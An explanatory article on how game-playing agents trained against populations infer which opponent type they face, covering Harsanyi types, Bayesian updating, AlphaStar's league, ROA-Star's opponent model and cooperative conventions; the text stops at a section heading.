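# How game-playing agents trained against many opponents work out which kind they face

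## Opponent types, populations and how a type can be inferred

Opponent inference is the task of working out, from behaviour alone, what kind of agent one is playing with or against. In machine learning, it comes up when developers train a game-playing agent against many others and then enter it in a match without telling it which of them it faces. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar was trained this way, as are many programs that researchers build to cooperate with strangers. A card player at a new table faces a similar task and usually forms an opinion within a few hands, such as that one player bluffs and another folds to any raise. Researchers dispute whether trained agents form anything comparable and what such an "opinion" would be about, since the same few hands can support a guess about the stranger's habits, a guess about what the stranger wants, or merely a decision to raise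 more often.

Here, "opponent" means any other agent in the environment, cooperative or adversarial, as in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017). This broad usage is useful because inferring a partner's type is the same problem as inferring a rival's.

### What the agent sees and what it does not

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) write this observation history as H = ⟨o¹, …, oᵗ⟩, with one entry per time step. A policy then gives a probability P(a | H) for every action a after every history H. Some policies react only to the current position, while others, such as those of players who learn or hold grudges, depend on much earlier events.

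The population is the set of opponents or partners an agent trains with. It is called a league if its members are still learning and the developers keep adding new ones. At the start of each episode (one match, from first move to last), the training procedure draws a member of the population and pairs the agent with it, without giving the agent a label for that member's type.

If an agent only ever faces one fixed opponent, it can treat that opponent as part of the environment. A given move in a given position has a stable distribution of consequences, which the agent can learn through practice. If opponents are drawn from a population, the same early attack from the same position may win against one member and lose against another. The difference comes from something that the draw fixes before the first move and that the agent can detect only through the opponent's actions. Statisticians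 call such a quantity a hidden variable. Here it is the opponent's type, meaning whatever property distinguishes one opponent from another.

Nothing in ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward signal) requires the agent to find the type out. Training pushes the agent's policy π towards a high value of

Σ P(θ) V(π, θ),

where θ runs over the types in the population, P(θ) is the frequency with which the draw produces each one, and V(π, θ) is what π earns on average against θ. A policy that maximises V(π, θ) for a single θ is the best reply to that opponent. A policy that maximises the whole sum is the best reply to the population. No term in the sum pays for a correct guess about θ. An agent might do well with one sturdy way of playing that suits nearly everybody, or it might open cautiously and then shift towards the best reply to whichever opponent the evidence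 favours. Allowing the shift can't hurt in principle, because a policy that may depend on the history is also free to ignore it. How much it helps depends on the game, and training may fail to find it.

An agent needs memory to shift its play to suit the opponent. A recurrent neural network stores its memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the latest observation: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). If some part of that list varies with the opponent's type, the agent has a type estimate, even if nobody designed one in. Albrecht and Stone classify this as implicit modelling, in which information about other agents is contained in some other structure, and they note that explicit models are easier to inspect directly.

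When an agent's inference about its opponent is implicit, researchers can study it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity without changing the network. They might record hidden states from a thousand matches against known opponents, train the probe on most of the matches and test it on the rest. Accuracy above chance means that the agent's memory contains information about the opponent, but not that the agent uses it. A memory that tracks the course of a game will incidentally hold some information about the opponent, because the opponent helped shape that course.

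### Harsanyi's lottery

The term "type" comes from economics. The game theorist John Harsanyi wanted to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. His running example was two firms that compete on price, each ignorant of the other's costs and finances. Analysing such a game directly leads to an infinite regress. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's payoffs, but also on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's payoffs, and so on.

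Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided the regress by replacing the game with an equivalent one that begins with a lottery. The lottery assigns each player a type. All the players know the odds, and each learns its own type but generally not the others'. Harsanyi wrote that one can equally picture the players as individuals drawn at random from hypothetical populations that contain a mixture of types. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about the outcome of a chance move, which game theorists already knew how to handle.

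Training against a population actually runs this lottery, many thousands of times. Unlike Harsanyi's players, who know the odds from the start, a trained agent can learn them only from the opponents it meets.

A player's type, in Harsanyi's sense, consists of the parameters of its own payoff function and the parameters of its beliefs about the other players. Harsanyi treats a strategy as a function of the type, specifying what the player would do for each type it might have. Two firms with quite different costs may set the same price, in which case a rival that sees only prices cannot tell their types apart.

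### From payoffs to ready-made policies

In artificial intelligence the word took hold in work on ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set it as a challenge to the field. One of their illustrations is a pick-up game of soccer, in which a good newcomer notices that the side has no goalkeeper and goes in goal, or sees that the others are weak and goes to the ball more often. They also proposed a way of scoring candidates:

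- Draw a task, and from a pool of possible teammates draw a team that is competent at it.
- Remove one member at random and put the candidate in its place.
- Record the team's score, do the same for the rival candidate, and add up the scores over many draws.

A candidate agent may know the pool of possible teammates in advance, but not which team it has joined. Stone and colleagues compared a capable ad hoc player to a toolbox with a tool for each class of teammate, plus a method for identifying the class. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that the agent can influence what its teammates do, but only in the ways that their existing policies allow.

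The natural way to sort teammates when filling a toolbox is by how they behave, so Mirsky and colleagues describe a type in this literature as a model of an action-selection policy. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a "blackbox" program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. They maintain that this agrees with Harsanyi, who let types govern strategies as well as payoffs. The point is fair to the extent that knowing the type gives the policy, once one fixes how each type chooses its strategy. But one cannot in general recover the payoffs and beliefs that produced a policy from the policy alone. The formal model of Albrecht and colleagues gives every type both a payoff function and a strategy function, and the black-box reading keeps only the strategy.

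The choice between the two readings can change results. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) sets the payoffs so that each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns *b*, which is less than 0. When the number of rounds is finite and the players' rationality is common knowledge, reasoning backwards from the last round leads to defection throughout, yet people in experiments often cooperate for a good while. Kreps and colleagues asked whether a little uncertainty about the other player could explain this.

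In their first model, one player allows a small chance that the other can play only tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move. This is a type in the ready-made sense, and that small chance is enough to sustain cooperation. The number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. In the second model, the doubt is about payoffs: the other player may enjoy mutual cooperation, which would put that player's a below 1. Cooperation now requires doubt on both sides, and even then the game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation.

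A footnote in the same work shows how to turn one reading into the other. A player who can play only tit-for-tat can be redescribed as one who has every strategy available but whose payoffs make tit-for-tat dominant. Something similar is possible for any behaviour, since one can always write down a payoff that the behaviour maximises, but a "goal" of that sort only restates the policy. Goal attribution here means explaining and predicting an agent's behaviour by what it is trying to bring about, so that the predictions change correctly when circumstances change.

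Suppose a partner in a cooking game has walked to the left-hand counter twenty times and returned with an onion each time, and then the onions are moved to the right. An estimate of the partner's habit predicts another walk to the left, while an estimate of its goal predicts a walk to the right. The partner's complete policy also specifies what it would do after the move, because a complete policy covers every possible history, but the twenty trips are not enough to identify that policy. Albrecht and Stone note that it is generally hard to extend observed actions to new situations without knowing the agent's preferences. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent maximises something and to work out what. This assumption is risky, and it is a poor one for an opponent that follows a fixed script.

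### Bayes' rule for types

However one reads the word, the arithmetic of inferring a type is the same. Bayes' rule gives

P(type | history) ∝ P(history | type) × P(type).

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the type before play begins. The likelihood, P(history | type), is the product over all rounds of the probabilities that the type would have given to the opponent's actual moves. (The agent's own moves add no evidence, because their probabilities, given the history up to that point, are the same under every type.) The sign ∝ means that the likelihood times the prior must still be divided by its sum over all types, so that the results add up to 1. These results are the posterior, the probabilities of the possible types after the observations so far.

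Suppose an agent plays an iterated prisoner's dilemma against one of three types of opponent: always-cooperate, always-defect or tit-for-tat. The types are equally likely at first, and each makes its intended move with probability 0.9 and slips, making the other move, with probability 0.1. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* by Au and Nau studies the "noisy" version of the game, which has slips of this kind. To keep the example short, the opponent moves after seeing the agent's move in each round, so tit-for-tat copies the move the agent has just made.

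The agent cooperates and sees cooperation. That reply has a probability of 0.9 under always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, and 0.1 under always-defect. The weights are therefore 9 for always-cooperate, 1 for always-defect and 9 for tit-for-tat, which sum to 19. The agent then defects and sees defection. For always-cooperate that reply would be a slip, so its weight falls from 9 to 0.9. Always-defect goes from 1 to 0.9, and tit-for-tat from 9 to 8.1. Dividing each weight by the new total of 9.9 gives the last column.

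| Opponent's type | At the start | After cooperation meets cooperation | After defection then meets defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1/3 | 9/19 | 1/11 |
| Always-defect | 1/3 | 1/19 | 1/11 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/3 | 9/19 | 9/11 |

Two observations raise the probability of tit-for-tat from one in three to more than four in five, but only the defection separates it from always-cooperate. As long as the agent cooperates, the two types intend the same moves, so each new round multiplies both weights by the same number and their odds are still even after a hundred rounds. An agent that has learned always to cooperate will therefore never get the evidence to distinguish them, however good its memory. Albrecht and Stone report a theorem, proved by Kalai and Lehrer in 1993, that under a condition on the players' beliefs, their predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the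 truth. The agent that always cooperates already predicts as well as it can, yet it still cannot tell which of the two types it faces.

Testing an opponent by defecting can lower the agent's payoff. With the payoffs of Kreps and colleagues, and if neither player makes mistakes, a defection against tit-for-tat lowers the agent's payoff from 1 to 0. Against always-cooperate, it raises the payoff from 1 to a, and the agent can get the same gain in every later round because it now knows it can defect freely. If the two types are equally likely and a is 1.5, the expected gain equals the expected loss when two rounds are left, including the test round, and exceeds it when more are left. In the usual form of the game, where both players move at once, the agent also learns the opponent's type a round later, because tit-for-tat punishes a defection only on its next turn.

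Testing an opponent to learn its type can do much more harm than this. Albrecht and Stone warn that exploratory actions may change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways. For example, if an opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, defecting would reveal its type but also end the cooperation. Opponents can also have reasons to conceal their type. In the first model of Kreps and colleagues, a rational player imitates tit-for-tat until the game nears its end, and until then the other player's initial suspicion about its type does not change.

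A posterior only ranks the types on the list. Albrecht and Stone point out that all the probability can settle on one model even when that model is badly wrong. If the opponent in the example had been choosing by coin toss, it would have produced the same two replies one time in four, and the agent would still have given tit-for-tat a probability of 9/11. The risk is greatest with a held-out opponent, which researchers use only for testing and the agent never met in training.

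### Four views and three questions

It is debatable how a trained agent deals with opponent types, since it is given neither a list of types nor an instruction to apply Bayes' rule. One view is that agents trained in leagues win without identifying their opponent, by playing in a way that works well against every member of the population. Another is that they track patterns of behaviour, and that a type is a policy or a family of similar policies, as in the type-based planning methods of ad hoc teamwork. A third is that agents attribute goals to their opponents, which makes "type" closer to Harsanyi's meaning. A fourth is that agents keep only the information that changes their best reply. On this view, an agent sure that it was not facing tit-for-tat would have no reason to distinguish always-cooperate from always-defect, because the best reply to both is to defect.

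Three questions divide these views:

- Do agents that train only for reward come to infer who they face at all?
- When an opponent's goal and its habits come apart, as they do once somebody moves the onions, which of the two do the agents' estimates follow?
- Do agents act on the estimates that a probe can read from their memory, or does the information sit there unused?

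## The view that league-trained agents win without identifying their opponent

The case for the view that league-trained agents win without identifying their opponent rests on a property of two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In these games, an agent can guarantee itself a decent result against every possible opponent while knowing nothing about the one it faces. A StarCraft II match between two players is such a game.

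### Safety without recognition

Let R(μ, ν) be the average payoff to the first player when it follows policy μ and its opponent follows policy ν. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, μ* and ν*, from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, this means that

R(μ, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν*) ≤ R(μ*, ν) for all μ and ν.

The middle term is the value of the game. The inequality on the right guarantees that a player who follows μ* earns at least this value, whatever ν is. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium policy plays each move with probability 1/3. It earns 0 on average against both a world champion and somebody who always plays rock, so the player doesn't need to know which of them it faces.

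Equal mixing in rock-paper-scissors is safe, but it averages 0 per round against a player who always picks rock, while paper would win 1. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on exploiting opponents in poker, describes a trade-off in which equilibrium play may miss gains against a systematically weak opponent, while a best reply can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. A policy's exploitability is the extra payoff, beyond the value of the game, that an opponent can get by countering it perfectly. Equal mixing has an exploitability of 0, while constant paper has an exploitability of 1 and loses that amount every round once the supposed rock player switches to scissors.

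Recognizing an opponent can increase an agent's winnings in small poker games. In *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent with an extra network that encodes the opponent's past play earned more than a baseline agent without that network against every weak test opponent, in both of the games tried. In the larger game, Leduc hold'em, the two agents were about equally safe, since both came close to breaking even against a computed equilibrium policy. They differed in how much they won from opponents who made mistakes, but hardly differed against very cautious opponents, who leave little to win.

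Between evenly matched sides, equilibrium play guarantees only winning half the time. An equilibrium player wins more than that if its opponents make errors that hurt them even against a player who isn't trying to exploit errors. No such errors exist in rock-paper-scissors, but they are common in StarCraft, where leaving a worker idle or an army out of position hurts a player against almost any opponent. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, analysed the 90 games that DeepMind released from AlphaStar's matches against people. By Liu's estimate, AlphaStar playing as Protoss (one of the game's three races) made about 124 effective actions a minute, excluding camera movements, against 78 for its human opponents. Liu thinks that many of its wins came from accumulating small advantages in controlling units. An agent can win many games that way without identifying its opponent.

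An agent can learn from its opponent's actions without identifying the opponent. When a poker player using an equilibrium strategy sees a raise, it becomes more confident that the other player holds good cards. It bases this on how often an equilibrium opponent would raise with each hand, not how often this one does, so it draws the same conclusion whoever raised. In StarCraft, a "fog of war" hides whatever the player's own units and buildings cannot see. An agent that spots a building for making aircraft can likewise prepare for aircraft. It has learned about the state of the match, but perhaps nothing about what sort of player it faces.

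### How AlphaStar's league works

DeepMind's league was a large practical attempt to approximate such a policy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, began with a known weakness of self-play, in which an agent trains against its own current version. Such an agent can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely. For example, it can learn strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, and then B again to beat C.

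An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent to find a best reply to a uniform mixture of all its previous policies. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. Vinyals and colleagues kept the idea but made the mixture non-uniform and added agents trained to find faults in other agents.

Every agent in the league started from a network trained to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then learned in parallel for 44 days and from time to time added frozen copies of themselves to the league as permanent opponents, almost 900 in all.

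| Learning agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3, one per race) | Itself, all past players, and in particular those it struggles with | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (3) | The main agents, or their past copies while it is still losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
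| League exploiter (6) | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With probability 25% |

Neither kind of exploiter needs to be good at StarCraft in general. A main exploiter only has to find one trick that the main agents can't handle. Once it does, a copy of it stays in the league for other agents to practise against, and the exploiter starts again from human-like play to look for another trick. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

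The matchmaking decides how often a main agent meets each of these opponents. It plays 35% of its games against itself. Another 50% go to what Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws on all past players. The last 15% go to old main agents that it can no longer beat and to past main exploiters, or to more self-play if there are none. Under the prioritised scheme, agent A meets opponent B with probability

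f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, with p a positive number that controls how strongly the hardest opponents dominate. Suppose that p is 2 and that A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays the first opponent about 1% of the time, the second 28% and the third 71%. An opponent that A always beats drops out altogether. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the scheme uses f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. The same three opponents would then get 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

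Any population-trained agent tries to maximise the sum Σ P(θ) V(π, θ), and this weighting makes the frequencies P(θ) higher for opponents the agent is weak against. Vinyals and colleagues describe the result as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst case, whereas uniform sampling would maximise the average. An agent that maximises its average can ignore a rare trick that beats it every time.

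In smaller test runs, on one map and with Protoss on both sides, the main agent's Elo rating, a measure of relative playing strength, was 1,540 with no exploiters in the league, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. Plain self-play produced almost as high a rating as self-play combined with prioritised matchmaking (1,519 against 1,540), but the agent forgot more about how to beat its past versions. Its lowest win rate against any of them averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the combination.

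Vinyals and colleagues also searched the full league for rock-paper-scissors triples in which each member beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that involved an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. Recent main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. They also kept improving against 17 held-out strategies, including an early attack with flying units. DeepMind then entered the agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service, without giving them their opponents' identities. The agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

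We would expect these results from a policy that plays well against every opponent, but the agent may still be recognizing its opponents, since the win rates would be the same. If three exploiters beat one another in a cycle, there may be a single plan that beats all of them, and a strong enough player will find it. If there is no such plan, the agent has to tell the three apart during the match to keep winning when the matchmaker keeps choosing the hardest opponent.

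### How close AlphaStar came to an equilibrium

The convergence result for fictitious self-play applies to the mixture of all past policies, not the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to the past mixture is usually a single move, so the current policy nearly always plays only rock, only paper or only scissors. An opponent who notices can beat it, even though the record of moves approaches one third each over time. DeepMind entered single networks on Battle.net. A single network can randomise its own play, but the theorem does not ensure that the last one trained does so in the right proportions.

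AlphaStar's games suggest that it won without identifying its opponent. Liu found that it played nearly a single strategy with each race. In 93.3% of its games as Zerg, it built a second base and then attacked with a unit called the Ravager, and as Protoss it mostly harassed its opponent with the same two kinds of unit. Liu attributes this to the training objective, because a best reply to a mixture of opponents can be a single strategy. This is plausible for openings, which an agent must choose before it has seen anything its opponent does. Later in the game, a best reply may depend on what the opponent has done, so the objective alone does not explain a shortage of alternative plans at that stage.

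A predictable player can do well against strangers but badly against opponents who can study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that their Battle.net trial did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, one commenter reports that a streamer won seven of ten games against AlphaStar at a public event and had largely worked out how it played by the end. Ten games is a small sample, but an opponent could not exploit an equilibrium strategy even after working it out.

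Individual losses fit the same pattern. In one of Liu's cases, a human player used a cannon rush, building defensive cannons beside the opponent's base and creeping forward. AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual version, but this player put a cannon behind two other buildings in a narrow space. AlphaStar's workers split up to attack the buildings, and the player finished the cannon in time. In another game, AlphaStar attacked a position held by Lurkers, which are invisible until the attacker brings a detector. Its army moved back and forth under fire for minutes, but AlphaStar never built a detector, although it could have. The second failure can hardly have been a failure to recognise the player, because the right response to Lurkers is the same whoever owns them.

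These losses show that AlphaStar fell short of an equilibrium, but they don't show whether it identified its opponents. It may have played a generally robust strategy that still had weaknesses. One of its habits looks like a clear example of this robustness. It regularly made more workers than it needed, apparently as insurance against early raids, instead of finding out whether a raid was coming.

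### What AlphaStar's policy could know about its opponent

The network's inputs limit what it could have inferred. Besides the history of the match, AlphaStar's policy takes an input called z, which describes a strategy for AlphaStar itself to follow, not the opponent it faces. Vinyals and colleagues extracted z from human games. It lists the first 20 buildings and units that the human player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades present during the game. In training, a main agent often received a randomly chosen z and earned extra reward for following it closely, which kept the strategies in the league varied. AlphaStar played on Battle.net without a z.

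Vinyals and colleagues used the opponent's observations in training, but only as input to the value function, which estimates from the current situation how the match will end. This function is trained alongside the policy, which learns by comparing what happened with the estimate. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, adding the opponent's observations raised the trained agent's average win rate from 22% to 82%. The gain shows only that better estimates improve learning. The policy never received the opponent's observations, and an agent doesn't use the value function in a real match.

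The policy had only ordinary observations to go on. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it received the opponent's chosen race, a coarse label of type that the game gives every player. Its inputs also included enemy units in view, snapshots of enemy buildings it had seen earlier, and any enemy upgrades a human player would know about. It used an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, for memory. These inputs are enough to estimate the opponent's type, provided that the agent scouts.

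Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether AlphaStar scouted its opponents. The original poster faulted it for lacking a reactive decision tree, in which the plan it follows depends on what it sees. One commenter first agreed, saying that AlphaStar checked for approaching armies but not for the buildings that reveal a plan early. The commenter withdrew this after watching two members of the AlphaStar team go through some games, including one in which AlphaStar looked for a particular Zerg building, and concluded that it scouts, though not as well as it does other things. Another participant rejected the idea that reinforcement learning can't produce this kind of reasoning, arguing that it is one more computation that training could find given a large enough network and enough time. This argument allows for recognition in principle but is not evidence that AlphaStar had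 it.

A probe trained to read the opponent's strategy from AlphaStar's hidden state would give the most direct evidence on whether the agent identifies its opponent, but nobody appears to have published one.

The nearest thing to it comes from *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), in which Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent built their own version of AlphaStar and had it play 150 matches against each of four opponents with different strategies. They collected the agent's LSTM states at several stages of the game and plotted them with t-SNE, which maps points with many coordinates onto two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. The states showed no obvious separation by opponent.

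This is only weak evidence that AlphaStar did not identify its opponents. The hidden state must also represent the agent's own economy and army, which may dominate the distances that t-SNE tries to preserve. A probe can find a direction in the state that differs between opponents even if the t-SNE plot shows a single cloud. The agent was also a replica, trained for at most ten days on a single game map.

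### ROA-Star and the case for an explicit opponent model

Huang and colleagues focused more on what AlphaStar lacked than on what it retained. Their system, ROA-Star, keeps the league but changes how the exploiters search and what information the agents have about their opponents.

Vinyals and colleagues observed that AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their replica, but suspected that searching freely through all of StarCraft for a weakness in a strong opponent had become too hard for the exploiters. They therefore gave most exploiters a particular strategy z to work on, from a set of 193 taken from human games, and kept it fixed until the exploiter's next reset.

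- Exploitative exploiters start from the current main agent and practise a strategy with which it already wins often. They look for weaknesses in the fine control of units.
- Explorative exploiters start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent executes badly. They earn reward for each item in the prescribed build order up to the first mistake, and a further training term pushes them towards the item they missed. They look for weaknesses in overall strategy.

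At each reset, an exploiter becomes explorative with probability 50% and exploitative with probability 30%. Otherwise it searches freely, as in AlphaStar.

The second change is an opponent model. An encoder network takes in only what the agent has seen of the enemy's units, buildings and technology, and compresses it into a short list of numbers, h. A decoder must then predict from h what the fog hides: how many of each unit and building the opponent has, which technologies it is researching, and whether it has put important buildings somewhere unusual. With y for the hidden facts and o for the observations so far, the two networks learn by minimising

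−E[log p(y | h)] + β KL(q(h | o) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps the distribution of h close to a standard bell curve, so that h carries only the detail needed for the predictions. β sets the balance between the two. Huang and colleagues trained this model on human games, froze it, and fed h to every agent in the league. They also used the model to reward scouting. Every 30 seconds, an agent received a reward for any improvement in the model's predictions, and no penalty if they got worse.

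To test the opponent model by itself, the researchers trained two versions of the main agent for five days in their replica of AlphaStar, one with the model and one without. Both versions then played opponents that each specialised in one strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without opponent model | Win rate with opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with Void Rays (aircraft) | 54% | 60% |
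| Cloaked Dark Templar from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers with a teleporting upgrade | 22% | 52% |
| Attack with Disruptors (area damage) | 48% | 58% |

Over a hundred matches, chance could easily produce a gap of six points, but not one of thirty. The agents' choices of buildings support the same conclusion. Both versions favoured the same sequence of technology buildings, but the version with the opponent model departed from it more readily, sometimes from the first building. It more often opened with a Robotics Facility against the Stalkers, and it built more cannons against the Dark Templar.

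So the original design could have done better, and much better against the Stalkers. In the other three matchups, the version without an opponent model still won about half its games with much the same plan each time. This is roughly what the sturdy-generalist view would predict, with the Stalkers as one of the opponents a generalist handles poorly.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two changes by each agent's lowest win rate against the other main agents in the test. This was 6% for the AlphaStar replica, 19% with the opponent model alone, 21% with the new exploiters alone and 50% with both. Together the changes added 44 points, more than the 28 points expected from adding their separate gains. A likely reason is that better exploiters confront the main agent with a wider range of strategies, which makes it more useful to know which one the opponent will use. After ten days of training,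 the replica's lowest win rate against any model in either league was 1%, compared with 44% for ROA-Star. This supports the suspicion that the original exploiters had failed to expose serious weaknesses, at least in the replica.

These results are weaker evidence for opponent identification than the phrase "opponent modelling" suggests. The test with the opponent model also included the scouting reward, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more of the map rather than from interpreting it better. The model also predicts units, buildings and research, which are facts about the present state of the match that an equilibrium player would want to know too. Each opponent in the test stuck to one strategy, so estimating what it had built would have been practically the same as estimating what kind of player it was. When Huang and colleagues plotted h for four such opponents, the points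 were indistinguishable after 30 seconds, overlapped after three minutes and formed separate groups after six, by which time the opponents had built different armies.

Huang and colleagues say they aim to approximate a Nash equilibrium. They treat scouting and prompt response as part of what makes a policy hard to exploit, and do not present the opponent model as an alternative to equilibrium play. They also tested repeated play, which was not part of AlphaStar's Battle.net trial. Three leading professionals each played 20 matches against ROA-Star on a single map and could study its replays between games. ROA-Star led at first and did worse as they learned its habits, but it tied with two of them and beat the third 12 to 8.

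### Conventions among agents that train together

The equilibrium guarantee doesn't extend to cooperation. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria if both drivers do the same, but a driver who has learned one is not safe with a driver who has learned the other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found, in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, that agents trained together can do very well while paying almost no attention to one another, even though cooperative agents might seem to have more need to identify their partners.

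Tessera and colleagues' Prediction Game has four players. At each step, a player sees what its two neighbours just did, chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. The whole team earns reward for correct predictions. Players can predict one another without close observation if they all settle into a fixed pattern. Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent agents, agents without memory, and "blind" versions of both, which received no observations. They then replaced two of the four players with scripted ones that the agents had never met.

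| Agents | Score with the team they trained in | Score with two scripted players |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others in their own team, and sight helped little or not at all when the team changed. Tessera and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the agents' observations and their actions, which is zero when the two are independent. It was low, as was the mutual information between the recurrent agents' hidden states and their actions, so the agents had learned a convention rather than how to interpret their partners' behavior.

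Some standard benchmarks also made few demands of this kind. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other clues about cards they can't see, agents without memory scored almost the same as recurrent ones, though both made good use of the current observation. In tasks where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body, the agents without memory did better. Memory helped a great deal only in a small-scale combat game modelled on StarCraft. Even there, the measure shows only that actions depended on memory, which may have held the positions of units and nothing about the other players.

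Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside two scripted players, each of which cycled endlessly through a sequence of actions, repeating each action for a fixed number of steps. Every episode began at a random point in the cycle, so no convention agreed in advance could work. The recurrent agents now learned to predict their partners well, the agents without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed. Mutual information between actions and both observations and hidden states rose markedly. The network design was the same as before, but agents could no longer do well by ignoring their partners.

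In the first experiment, the agents had encountered only one team, so there was no type for them to infer. In the second, the random starting point was a hidden variable redrawn every episode, as an opponent's type is in population training. AlphaStar's league resembles the second experiment more than the first, since the matchmaker kept changing the opponent, and an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to keep to a convention. Population training can also teach an agent to infer which opponents it is playing, as it did in Simplex-NeuPL. But an agent could not score well with the cycling partners without tracking them, whereas a league makes tracking necessary only to the extent that no single way of playing beats everyone in it.

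## The view that a type is a pattern of behaviour

Tessera and colleagues paired recurrent agents with partners that cycled through a fixed sequence. The agents needed to know what their partners would do next, but not why. The behavioural view extends this to every case. It defines a type as a rule that turns histories into action probabilities, and holds that an agent that can predict the other player's actions has all it needs to choose a reply.

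The argument for this view is that another player affects the agent's reward only through that player's actions. Two opponents with different goals but the same policy would take the same actions with the same probabilities after every history, so whatever the agent did, its expected reward would be the same against either. Learning which goal the opponent had therefore could not increase that reward.

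But an agent sees only part of any policy, as with the partner that fetched onions, and has to infer the rest. The methods below differ mainly in whether they do this with an expert's list, records of past teammates, or a neural network trained on many players.

### Planning against a list of candidate policies

*Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination*, or HBA, starts from a list. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), the ad hoc agent does not know the true types, so a user supplies a set of candidates. The agent keeps a posterior over the candidates and plans against all of them at once, each weighted by its probability. With one other player, the expected payoff of an action a after history H is

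E(a | H) = Σ P(θ | H) Σ π(b | H, θ) Q(a, b | H),

where the sums run over the candidate types θ and the other player's actions b. Q(a, b | H) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of playing on from wherever a and b lead, assuming that the agent keeps choosing its best action by the same formula. The agent then takes the action with the highest E.

This calculation depends on a type only through its action probabilities π(b | H, θ), which also determine the posterior, so it does not use the type's payoff function.

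The agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example had reached probabilities of 1/11 for always-cooperate, 1/11 for always-defect and 9/11 for tit-for-tat. Averaging over the three types, and allowing for slips, it expects cooperation with probability 0.83 if it cooperates and 0.17 if it defects. If a is 1.5 and b is −0.5, cooperating is worth about 0.74 in the next round and defecting about 0.26, so the agent cooperates even though it hasn't settled which type it faces.

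A planner that looks further ahead can also account for what an action would reveal. In the version of Albrecht and colleagues, the agent updates its posterior along every imagined continuation, so E already includes the value of a test like defecting once, and the agent needs no separate rule for exploring. This depends on the true type being on the list. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample the continuations. Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior can significantly affect long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

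### When the posterior converges

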